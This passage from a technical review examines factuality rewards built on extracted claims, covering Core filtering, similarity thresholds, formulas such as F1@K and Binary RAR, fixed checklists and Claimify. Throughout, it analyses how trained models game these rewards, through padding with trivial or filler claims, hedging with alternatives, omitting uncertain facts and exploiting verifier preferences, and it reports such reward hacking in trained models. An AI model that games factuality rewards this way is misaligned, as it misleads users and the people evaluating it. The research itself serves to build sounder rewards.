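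The weights also decide whether Core keeps a combined claim or its parts. If claim c₁ splits into c₂ and c₃, Core keeps the combined claim when

P(c₁) < P(c₂) × P(c₃),

where each probability is conditional on the trivial claims. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a text stating that a coin lands both heads and tails. The extractor lists the combined claim and the two outcomes. Equal weights lead Core to keep the two outcomes, one of which must be true, for a score of 1/2. With informativeness weights, Core keeps the combined claim, because its probability is close to zero while the product for the two outcomes is about 1/4. The combined claim is false, so the text scores 0.

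The same rule could restore a relation that splitting removes. If an extractor lists the false claim "Curie moved to Paris because she had won a Nobel Prize" along with its two true parts, Core would probably keep only the full sentence, since the causal link makes it less probable than the two parts together. The score would then be 0/1 instead of 2/3.

Both cases depend on the extractor listing the combined claim. If one sentence of an answer dates Curie's Chemistry prize to 1910 and another dates it to 1911, the extractor will normally produce two claims. Neither entails the other, so Core keeps both and the answer scores 4/5. Core therefore stops a model from listing alternatives within a sentence but not across sentences.

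### What Core does to precise details

Core can also undo some of the splitting. The seven minimal claims in the original Curie answer include "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910". The dated claim entails the undated one, so Core keeps only the dated one. It does the same with the Physics prize claims. Five claims remain, and the score falls from 6/7 to 4/5.

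This changes the incentive to state an uncertain date. When the date is a separate claim, a correct date earns extra credit. Under Core, the dated claim replaces the undated one, so a correct date adds nothing to the score, and the model loses its credit for the prize if the date is wrong. The model is better off omitting any date it isn't sure of, as it would be with large claims. Jiang and colleagues don't test this effect, but it follows from their selection rule whenever the entailment model works correctly.

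### Tests on padded text

Jiang and colleagues trained models to produce padding to find out how much it could inflate a score. They wrote two example texts by hand about each of five people, one uninformative and one repetitive. The uninformative texts include claims such as that Song Kang has a name and that Adil Rami can move. Each repetitive text rephrases a single fact, such as that Kalki Koechlin is Indian, about twenty times.

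Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, imitated these examples to write texts about roughly a thousand other people. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the resulting texts. The tuned models wrote this way when given an ordinary request for a biography.

The table gives average precision in percent without and with Core.

| Subject and score | Ordinary Mistral | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
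|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.7 | 35.4 → 5.4 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.4 | 36.0 → 4.4 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.4 | 72.7 → 1.0 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.7 | 80.7 → 1.2 |
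| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.1 |

GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 82.2% without Core, 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones, but only 0.68% with it. The average probably fell so low because most of the GPT-2 biographies had no claims left and scored zero, though Jiang and colleagues don't state how they score a text with no claims.

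GPT-2 gained much less from repetition in biographies, where it scored only 35.4% even without Core. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model needs some knowledge of its subject before it can repeat a true fact. Padding also raised scores little in medicine, where Mistral's ordinary answers already scored 83.4%. An extra claim must be very likely to be true to raise an average that high.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding could hide errors. They extracted the supported claims from ordinary answers and had GPT-3.5 make each one false with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the claims back into a text, to which they added sentences from the tuned models. Without Core, the corrupted texts outscored the clean originals once they had enough padding, in some comparisons fewer than ten sentences. With Core, their scores stayed fairly stable and never passed those of the clean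 texts. This test is the closest to a training reward, because a reward has to rank a padded answer with errors below an accurate one.

These results show that the trick works and that Core can detect it in this form. The tuned models learned it by imitating examples, so it remains unclear whether a model would discover it through reward. The padding also closely resembles the list of trivial claims. The handwritten examples state that people exist, have certain abilities and are known to somebody, all of which are on the list. A model in training could learn to use other easy claims, such as that Curie had colleagues, and it is unknown how reliably Core would catch those. A true but irrelevant statement, such as that Warsaw is in Poland, isn't trivial by Core's definition, so Core can exclude it only with an optional relevance judgement that gives irrelevant claims zero weight.

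The repetitive examples were also supposed to include lists of alternatives, but the ones in the paper contain only paraphrases, so the coin example is the only evidence that Core handles alternatives.

### Effects on ordinary text

Core also lowers the scores of unpadded text, by under two points in culture and geography but by twelve points in medicine. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be because useful medical advice often consists of general statements, which are hard to distinguish from trivial ones.

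Wanner and colleagues applied Core to the biographies in their DnDScore study. With claims from the Russell-style prompt, Core reduced the average number per biography from 43.5 to 24.0, while the average FActScore fell only from 33.0 to 32.3. With context added to the claims, Core removed more of them, reducing the average from 43.5 to 20.9, because context makes claims overlap and so more of them entail one another. The average FActScore then fell from 46.0 to 43.5.

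By Core's standard, almost half of the claims in ordinary biographies are redundant, but they are about as accurate as the rest. Removing them makes little difference when comparing average scores, but it could matter more in a reward. With 24 claims instead of 43, each error lowers the score nearly twice as much, and scores change the most for answers whose errors were in repeated claims. The study doesn't report how often removing redundant claims reverses the ranking of two answers to the same prompt.

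Core also misses some repeats. In a biography of Dr. Dre, it kept several claims that all meant he was a rapper. Context had been added to the source sentences before they were split, which left the same fact in slightly different wording. A model in training could exploit this weakness by finding paraphrases that the entailment model fails to match.

Jiang and colleagues compared three entailment models to test how much the choice matters. The scores of individual biographies correlated at 0.98 or higher between models. However, the biographies were ordinary text from Mistral, so the test doesn't show whether the models also agree on text written to get past the filter.

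### Cheaper filters

The simplest alternative is to instruct the model to avoid or remove duplicates. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a system for splitting sentences into claims and repairing the results, ends its extraction prompt with the rule "Avoid duplicates." *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, uses a more detailed prompt to clean up a finished list. The model keeps one claim from any group that conveys the same fact in different words, but does not count claims about the same subject as duplicates if their focus or details differ.

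There is little evidence on how well such instructions work. Tran and colleagues report that, with Qwen3-8B on a set of compound sentences, 1.9% of the claims from their prompt were near-duplicates, compared with 5.7% from FActScore's prompt. Another table in the same paper lists 4.2% for what appears to be the same test of their prompt, which would make the advantage much smaller. The prompts also differ in several other rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the duplicate rule.

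An instruction also can't prevent repeats that the extractor never processes together. If an answer repeats a fact two paragraphs later, an extractor that works sentence by sentence, like VeriScore's, will list it again. Only a prompt that covers the whole list of claims can remove the second copy.

Another method that takes little compute is a similarity threshold, which needs only one call to a small embedding model per claim. The model turns each claim into a vector, and the filter treats two claims as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds a set value. Tran and colleagues set the threshold at 0.92 and delete the duplicate that covers less of the content.

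In tests on 8,400 sets of claims, lowering the threshold to 0.80 increased the share of claims flagged as duplicates by 10 to 11 percentage points, and the filter confused distinct facts, such as the year a ruler was born and the year his reign began. Raising the threshold to 0.95 instead reduced the share by 2 to 3 points, and the filter missed real paraphrases, such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y".

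Tran and colleagues' examples suggest that no similarity threshold separates paraphrases from distinct facts. They put the similarity of "X said Y" and "According to X, Y" at about 0.93 to 0.95. "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" are distinct facts, but their similarity is about 0.94, so a filter set at 0.92, which Tran and colleagues consider a good compromise, would delete one of them.

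They report that such false alarms make up only 0.1% of flagged pairs, based on 200 pairs checked by hand. That percentage can't come from 200 pairs, because a single false alarm would be 0.5%. The check also covers only flagged pairs, so it doesn't measure how many duplicates the filter misses.

The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. When Tran and colleagues used a different embedding model for repairs without changing the threshold, the share of outputs that passed all their checks fell from 90% to 45%. The quality of the final claims hardly changed, so the drop had more to do with the threshold's calibration than with the claims.

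When filtered claims are used to compute a reward, the most serious mistake would be to delete a false claim as a duplicate. The claims that Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1910 and that she won it in 1911 differ by one digit, so their similarity is probably very high. If an answer contains both and the filter deletes the 1910 claim, the score rises to 4/4. An entailment model that works correctly would keep both, because neither claim implies the other.

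A similarity threshold also doesn't remove trivial claims that differ from one another. It would keep both "Curie had a name" and "Curie could breathe" because they aren't paraphrases. Removing them requires a list of trivial claims, like Core's, or a separate judgement of whether each claim is informative.

### Filters inside a training reward

No published training run appears to have used Core, or a similar filter, in a reward for long factual answers. The closest example is from a different task. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) trains a model to maintain a written description of its surroundings and predict what it will observe next. Part of the reward penalises pairs of facts in the description if a classifier scores either entailment or contradiction above 0.5. The contradiction check goes further than Core and would apply to a date stated as both 1910 and 1911. A penalty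 is safer than deletion here, because deletion might remove the incorrect year and hide the error.

A reward can also avoid crediting repeated claims by counting facts from a fixed list. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* defines recall as the share of reference facts that appear in the answer, so a fact counts once however often the model states it. Trivial claims don't raise recall unless they are on the list. But the method is also meant to improve precision, which it defines over the claims in the answer, so paraphrases and trivial claims can still raise precision.

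Training on claim counts doesn't always make a model more repetitive. FactAlign has no separate term for repetition, yet when Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with it, the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. This was one run with a model that was already very repetitive, and counting repeated sentences can miss paraphrases. Claims per 100 words rose in the same run, but Amatya and colleagues don't report how many of the additional claims stated something new.

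## Turning claim counts into a reward, and what trained models did with it

Extraction, filtering and verification leave two counts, S and T, which a formula must combine into one reward. If the reward is plain precision, S/T, a model can raise it by leaving out doubtful claims or by adding safe ones. Researchers have changed the formula to discourage one or both strategies. Each change also alters how much the reward depends on the extractor.

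### Five formulas on the same claims

The table shows how five formulas score the original Curie answer, split into four claims and into seven, and a longer answer with 30 of 40 claims supported. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of being supported is above the value in the last column.

| Formula | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 | 30 of 40 | One more claim helps above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
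| S/T | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | S/T |
| S/(T + 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | S/(T + 1) |
| log(1 + S) | 1.39 | 1.95 | 3.43 | 0 |
| F1@20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.86 | S/(T + 20) while S is below 20, then S/T |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use S/(T + 1) to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The extra 1 multiplies precision by T/(T + 1), which is 0.80 for four claims, 0.88 for seven and 0.98 for forty. Splitting the Curie answer into seven claims instead of four therefore raises its score from 0.60 to 0.75. Of that increase, 0.09 comes from higher precision, because the one error is a smaller share of the total, and 0.06 comes from the larger multiplier. The multiplier's effect almost disappears for an answer with dozens of claims.

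The extra 1 also stops a model from gaining by making only its safest claim. Suppose a model could make six claims, with 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30% chances of being supported. Its expected precision is highest, at 0.95, if it makes only the first. Under S/(T + 1), the first claim alone earns an expected 0.475, while the first four together earn 0.67, the highest possible. The formula doesn't discourage padding, because adding a safe claim raises S/(T + 1) just as it raises S/T.

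The detail term, log(1 + S), grows with the number of supported claims, and unsupported claims don't affect it, so adding any guess with a nonzero chance of being supported raises the term's expected value. An extractor that splits every claim in two adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the term for every long answer. This bonus cancels within a GRPO group if the extractor splits all answers equally finely, but if it splits one style more finely, answers in that style keep an advantage.

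F1@K, which VeriScore uses for evaluation, combines precision with a rough substitute for recall. It sets a target of K supported claims, defines recall as S/K with a maximum of 1, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to

2S/(T + K).

With K at 20, the four-claim Curie answer scores 0.25, and adding a guess with only a 13% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Once an answer has K supported claims, only precision matters, and the chance of support that a further claim must exceed to raise the expected score jumps to S/T. The extractor affects when an answer reaches that point. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 gains on average from any further claim with more than a 38% chance of support. If a finer extractor splits each claim in two and precision stays the same, the answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, and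 the threshold becomes 75%.

Researchers usually set K to the median number of claims per answer across many models. Amatya and colleagues count extracted claims, while Luo and colleagues count only supported ones. When Amatya and colleagues calculated K from different pools of models, it ranged from 5 to 29 for biographies, and the untrained model's score for identical answers ranged from 0.442 to 0.331. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but when the score is used as a reward, K also determines how likely a guess must be to be correct before it is worth making. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reject K as "semi-arbitrary" and report S itself.

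FactAlign labels its training answers by F1@100, which sets a target of 100 supported claims that few answers reach. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 30.5 supported claims out of 46. At those counts, adding a guess with a 21% chance of being supported raises the score. The released FactAlign model, which was trained from this Llama model, doesn't appear to have learned to guess, since it made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without part of the original data mixture, unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

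An all-or-nothing formula gives 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. With a perfect verifier, splitting claims more finely can't change which of two answers scores higher. The Curie answer, for example, scores 0 at every claim size. Padding doesn't raise the score either. But the formula creates the strongest possible incentive to omit claims, because including any uncertain claim lowers the chance of a perfect score.

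The formula can also magnify the verifier's errors. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another, a fully correct answer has an expected precision of 0.98 however finely the extractor splits it. But its chance of passing an all-or-nothing check falls from 0.87 with seven claims to 0.45 with 40.

Actual error rates are probably higher. In a human audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting only claims on which both annotators agreed. On Alpaca-Fact, VeriScore accepted 62% of the untrained model's claims. If the audit's rates held there, it wrongly rejected about 18% of the claims the evidence supported. At that rate, a correct answer with seven claims would pass a quarter of the time, and a correct answer with 40 claims would almost never pass.

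### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

The reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues has three terms:

R = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ.

J is 1 if the untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judges the answer better than one of its own, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. The Leon Wildes answer shows why the reward needs a relevance term. Correct facts about immigration law raise the first two terms, and only J can reflect that they don't answer the question.

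Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained models with different combinations of the reward terms to find out what each term did. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the untrained model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
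| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The extraction and verification method was the same for every trained model, so the differences reflect the formula and chance variation between runs.

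With the precision term alone, the number of supported claims rose by more than a quarter, even though Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that a precision reward makes answers less detailed. The win rate still fell, which they attribute to facts that were less relevant to the question. This is consistent with how the reward is calculated, since adding safe claims raises both precision and the number of supported claims.

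Adding the detail term raised precision by almost five more points and lowered the win rate further. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less pertinent. The detail term itself probably had little to do with this. At a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision adds about 0.05. The precision term already rewarded the same padding, and the model in this run may simply have learned to pad sooner. One result per setting isn't enough to rule that out.

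The detail term matters more at a weight of 0.1. For an answer with the untrained model's average counts, one more claim needs a 50% chance of support to raise S/(T + 1). With the detail term included, 42% is enough. The model trained with this weight produced 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, but its win rate again fell below 50%, even though the reward included the relevance term.

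The relevance term had the clearest benefit, raising the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% while lowering precision by 1.6 points. But it adds at most 0.1 to the reward. Adding twelve filler claims (supported claims that don't address the question) to the untrained model's average counts would raise S/(T + 1) by more than that, and with the larger detail term, eight would be enough to outweigh it. The relevance term therefore reduces the gain from padding, but padding can still raise the total reward.

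Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model, so the reward behind their headline gains of 23 points in precision and 23% in supported claims had no detail term. This model's win rate ranged from 65% on LongFact, whose prompts call for answers of several paragraphs, to 47% on a set of especially hard prompts.

They also compare it with a DPO model, which reached nearly the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. Part of that gap comes from the reward rather than the training method, because they chose the DPO pairs by precision alone. The online model trained on precision alone is a closer match to the DPO model, and its win rate was 43.5%.

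Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different extractor and verifier models for the final evaluation than for training, which guards against a model that has learned the quirks of one verifier. But both sets of models follow VeriScore's rules, which give irrelevant claims full credit, so the evaluation shares any weaknesses in those rules. The win rate is the only measure in the table that can reflect filler, and it comes from a language model's judgments because the study had no human raters.

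### Checking the whole answer without extracting claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues train without extracting claims. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the evidence, and 0 otherwise. They store up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. During training, a search program picks the eight passages that best match the answer, and a 32-billion-parameter language model compares them with the whole answer in one pass. This reward is two to four times faster to compute than a VeriScore reward.

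The table compares Qwen3-8B models trained with each reward on hallucination rate and AlpacaEval score. The hallucination rate is the share of extracted claims that a verifier finds unsupported. AlpacaEval is a benchmark where a language model judges answers to general instructions. The hallucination evaluation extracts claims even though the Binary RAR reward doesn't.

| Model | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, two long-form sets | AlpacaEval |
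|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.2% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Both online rewards greatly reduced hallucination, but only the VeriScore reward substantially lowered the AlpacaEval score. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval scores were closer (38.4 for the VeriScore reward and 43.0 for Binary RAR), but the long-form hallucination rates were further apart (46.9% and 37.7%, respectively).

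On biographies, the 8B model trained with Binary RAR made 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.6 against 8.8). An all-or-nothing reward favours omitting claims in any case, and here the model omitted mostly false ones.

These results don't show that extraction caused the VeriScore model's problems, because Binary RAR also differs from VeriScore in having only two values and in checking for contradictions instead of support. Chen, Asai and colleagues also mention no relevance term when they describe the VeriScore baseline. The precision-only model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also lost to its untrained version, and adding a relevance term reversed that. The drop to 42.2 is therefore better evidence against rewarding precision alone than against using extracted claims.

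Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three other rewards to find out which features mattered.

| Reward | Extracts claims | How it scores | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary VeriScore | Yes | 1 if precision reaches one half, otherwise 0 | Still sensitive to style, and general quality fell |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Yes | Share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict | The model wrote correct but less relevant statements |
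| Rating-based RAR | No | Rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10 | The model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles |

The rating-based reward shows that avoiding extraction isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Binary VeriScore shows that using only two values isn't enough either, but it isn't all-or-nothing, because an answer passes even if half of its claims are unsupported. The most informative comparison would be with a reward that extracts claims and equals 1 only if the evidence contradicts none of them, but that comparison is missing. Such a reward would differ from Binary RAR mainly in the extraction.

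When the verifier looks for contradictions, a true claim no longer fails because the search found no support for it. Such failures would make an all-or-nothing reward nearly impossible to earn on long answers. But an invented detail that none of the passages mentions also passes. The verifier also receives eight passages regardless of how many claims the answer makes, so it is more likely to miss errors in a long answer. The trained models can't have relied heavily on invented details to earn the reward, because the final evaluation counts such details as unsupported and the hallucination rate still fell.

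Like most online methods, binary RAR penalizes the model for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. Every passing answer gets the same reward, so only this penalty keeps the model from choosing the shortest ones. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the model produced brief, uninformative answers, as the arithmetic predicts, and its AlpacaEval win rate dropped. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained their main 8B model with the lower weight and the 4B model with the higher one, so the failure probably occurred with the 4B model, and the safe weight seems to depend on the model.

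Luo and colleagues later trained several models with both rewards as baselines for their method, and scored them by F1@K. Neither reward changed the score of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B by more than one point. Qwen3-14B gained 1.7 points with the VeriScore reward and 1.0 with Binary RAR, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.4 and 6.6. Scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points. F1@K also counts supported claims, so a model that becomes more accurate by writing less improves less on F1@K than on hallucination rate. Filler gets full credit under F1@K, so this comparison doesn't test the difference that appeared on AlpacaEval.

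### Five methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five factuality methods and evaluated the resulting models with the same extractor, verifier and prompts. FLAME, FactAlign and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues score claims from long answers. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, use rewards designed for short questions. None of the five methods produced a general improvement over the original model.

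Two gains on long answers were statistically significant, both on biographies after filtering out irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision was 0.372, against 0.283 for the untrained model, but its answers were a single sentence with 0.4 supported claims on average. The model trained with the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had an F1@20 of 0.342, against 0.325. Adding this model to the pool changes K from 20 to 23, and with that value the gain is no longer significant.

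The reward may not have caused the second gain. The imitation stage before reinforcement learning had already raised the unfiltered F1@20 from 0.370 to 0.394, and the score was 0.383 after the full training. Amatya and colleagues found the same pattern across the methods, with little change after the imitation stage.

In a first run by Amatya and colleagues, precision improved by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with gains of about 21 and 20 published by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a much smaller gain. The result is weak evidence against the published recipe, because they trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the original length, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward barely rose during the run. They say the run tests what a tenth of the training budget can achieve, rather than the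 method itself.

#### Filler in the trained models

The relevance filter that lowered precision by 4 to 15 points also identifies answers that contain filler. Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward. The model's reward rose with the number of these claims, and Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking.

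The reward gives credit for filler, but these figures don't show that training increased the amount of filler. The methods that write long answers each produced filler in between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies, and 36% is at the bottom of that range. The difference between the averages before and after relevance filtering also shows how much filler the answers contained on average.

| Prompts and model | Supported claims | Filler claims | Filler share |
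|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, untrained | 12.0 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Biographies, trained | 10.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Alpaca-Fact, untrained | 19.9 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Alpaca-Fact, trained | 17.6 | 4.4 | 25% |

The share hardly changed on biographies and rose by five points on Alpaca-Fact. These shares are also rough, because the filter removes many relevant claims. The ablation by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is better evidence that training can increase padding, since the win rate fell as the number of supported claims rose.

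Some answers earned high rewards for filler. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and described the profession instead. The first term of the reward for this answer was 0.93. When asked about Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of his first name and surname, and scored 0.75. These answers come from the first run, which left out the relevance term by mistake. Including it wouldn't have changed much, because it adds at most 0.1. The answer about garden designers would still have outscored a relevant answer with a first term below 0.83.

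Both the extraction and the formula contribute to that score. The model wrote that garden designers consider factors such as climate, soil type and the desired aesthetic. The extractor turned these into separate claims that search results easily support, so one general sentence earned credit several times. With larger claims, it would have earned less. In another answer, the extractor listed bare titles of songs by the singer Mindy Smith as claims, and the verifier accepted them. A relevance term can't correct this second problem, because her songs are relevant to a question about her.

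Amatya and colleagues also scored each model's answers with the other methods' rewards. The FLAME reward, which ranks answers by precision and was normalized by length for this test, scored the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME. The reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scored the answers of the model trained on it highest, but only because all the other models failed its format check. None of these comparisons varies the extractor while keeping the formula and the verifier fixed, so they can't measure how much extraction alone contributed.

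### Lists of claims fixed in advance

In all the rewards above, the denominator depends on the answer. If researchers instead prepare a list of facts before training and check which ones the answer contains, every answer to the same question has the same denominator.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF) builds such a checklist from the untrained model's knowledge. It samples eight of the model's answers to each question, extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia. It keeps the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant items. During training, a checker marks each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Recall is the share of all items marked consistent, and precision is that share when missing items are excluded.

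A checklist about Marie Curie might contain six facts: she was a physicist, was born in Warsaw, was born in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and discovered radium.

| Version of the answer | S/T | Checklist recall | Checklist precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the Chemistry prize in 1910 | 3/4 | 4/6 | 4/5 |
| Date corrected to 1911 | 4/4 | 5/6 | 5/5 |
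| Chemistry prize left out | 3/3 | 4/6 | 4/4 |
| Original with four facts about Warsaw added | 7/8 | 4/6 | 4/5 |
| Original with the discovery of radium added | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Unlike S/T, the checklist gives more credit for correcting the date than for leaving out the prize. Facts about Warsaw earn no credit, and rewriting the answer in shorter sentences wouldn't either. Claim size still matters, because a checklist that separates each prize from its year gives the prizes more weight. But the weighting is the same for every answer in a training group, so a model can't change it through its writing style.

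The checklist can't detect false claims about anything it doesn't cover. KLCF therefore adds a truthfulness term, which is the average score a trained model gives the claims extracted from the answer. With this term, the reward again depends on the extractor, and the model being trained can again raise its reward by adding safe claims. The full reward also includes a length penalty and a small term for general quality.

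An ablation with Qwen2.5-14B compares the two parts. In the LongFact columns, recall is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1, and the win rate is against the untrained model.

| Factual reward | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.8% | 0.614 | 0.685 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0% |
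| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6% |

Training with the checklist alone made answers more complete but hardly more accurate. Answers became more accurate when the reward used only the truthfulness term, but judges usually preferred the untrained model's answers. Using only that term also cut recall from 0.661 to 0.369 on a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, though not on LongFact. The very high win rates are partly due to a weak baseline, a model without instruction training that was given only ten examples to follow.

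Comparing KLCF with rewards based on FActScore helps separate the effect of its fixed checklist from the effect of rewarding more content. The models all started from the same instruction-following model. With a FActScore reward, LongFact recall was 0.406 and the win rate was 29.6%. Adding a bonus for the number of claims raised these to 0.652 and 70.3%, and KLCF reached 0.668 and 79.3%. Most of KLCF's improvement over the plain FActScore reward was therefore matched by adding a bonus for more claims. The checklist accounts for at most the remaining nine points of win rate, since KLCF also uses a different truthfulness score.

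Preparing the checklist in advance also saves time during training. After a one-time preparation of 20 hours, computing the reward took about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 11 for VeriScore when both ran in parallel. However, the checklist contains only facts that the untrained model stated in one of its eight samples and that Wikipedia supports, so a correct and important fact outside that set adds nothing to recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* presents this as a deliberate choice, since the aim is for the model to express what it already knows.

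Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, take the list from documents instead. Their method, RioRAG, is for models that receive web pages along with the question. A language model extracts short facts, called nuggets, from each page and merges them into one list without duplicates. The reward is the share of nuggets that the answer covers. Once an answer exceeds a set length l₀, its reward shrinks by a factor of

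exp[−k((l − l₀)/τ)^m],

where l is the answer's length and k, τ and m determine how steeply the reward falls.

This reward has no precision term. If the six Curie facts were the nuggets, the original answer and the one without the Chemistry prize would both score 4/6, so including the wrong date would not lower the score. An answer could hedge by giving both 1910 and 1911, and the checker might well count the nugget as covered. Until the answer reaches the length limit, adding a guess that might match a nugget can raise the score but not lower it.

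Even so, RioRAG lowered the hallucination score from 37.0 to 20.9 on RAGChecker, a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, and raised the share of reference facts covered from 38.3% to 66.3%. Hallucination likely fell because the model can read the pages the nuggets come from, so it gets more reward for copying from them than for inventing details. A fine-tuned baseline without this reward had a similar hallucination score, 22.6, but covered only 54.2% of the facts, so the clearer benefit of the nugget reward is more complete answers.

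The same dependence on the retrieved pages limits which errors the reward can correct. Wang and colleagues merge nuggets across pages, but their reward doesn't check them against other sources. If a page wrongly gives 1910 as the year of Curie's Chemistry prize and that date becomes a nugget, the model earns credit for repeating it.

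## Testing an extractor before and during training

Researchers can find many of the faults described so far before training starts by running the extractor on stored answers. Other faults appear only after a model has adapted to the reward. Researchers have published tested methods for checking the claims, but most of the checks below for the reward and the training run are recommendations based on how the reward is calculated and on precedents in related tasks.

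### Claimify and the quality of single claims

The most developed method for judging extracted claims comes from Metropolitansky and Larson, who designed it together with their own extractor, Claimify. Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and gives a language model each sentence with some of its neighbours as context. The model then works in three stages:

- Selection: it discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and cuts the unverifiable parts out of the others.
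- Disambiguation: it looks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. If most readers would settle on one reading from the context, it rewrites the sentence to match.
- Decomposition: it splits the clarified sentence into claims that make sense alone, and puts words inferred from the context in brackets.

When the context can't settle an ambiguity, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, not even the clear parts. This happened to 2.4% of sentences with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 5.4% with Mistral Large, on answers that weren't written to exploit the rule. If Claimify is used in a reward, one unclear phrase could keep an error in the same sentence from being checked. For example, if the Curie answer said that she won the Chemistry prize in 1910 "and they expanded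 it the next year", Claimify might discard the false date along with the unclear remark. It is therefore worth logging these refusals separately during training.

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extracted claims on entailment, coverage and decontextualization. A claim is entailed if it must be true when the source text is true. DecompScore also tests this kind of faithfulness. Coverage measures whether the claims contain the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest. Decontextualization measures whether a claim has enough context.

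They measure coverage by element, where an element is a separate piece of information in a sentence. Suppose an extractor turns the sentence about Curie's two prizes into the single claim that she won two Nobel Prizes. It has recognised that the sentence contains a claim but missed both years, so the wrong year goes unchecked.

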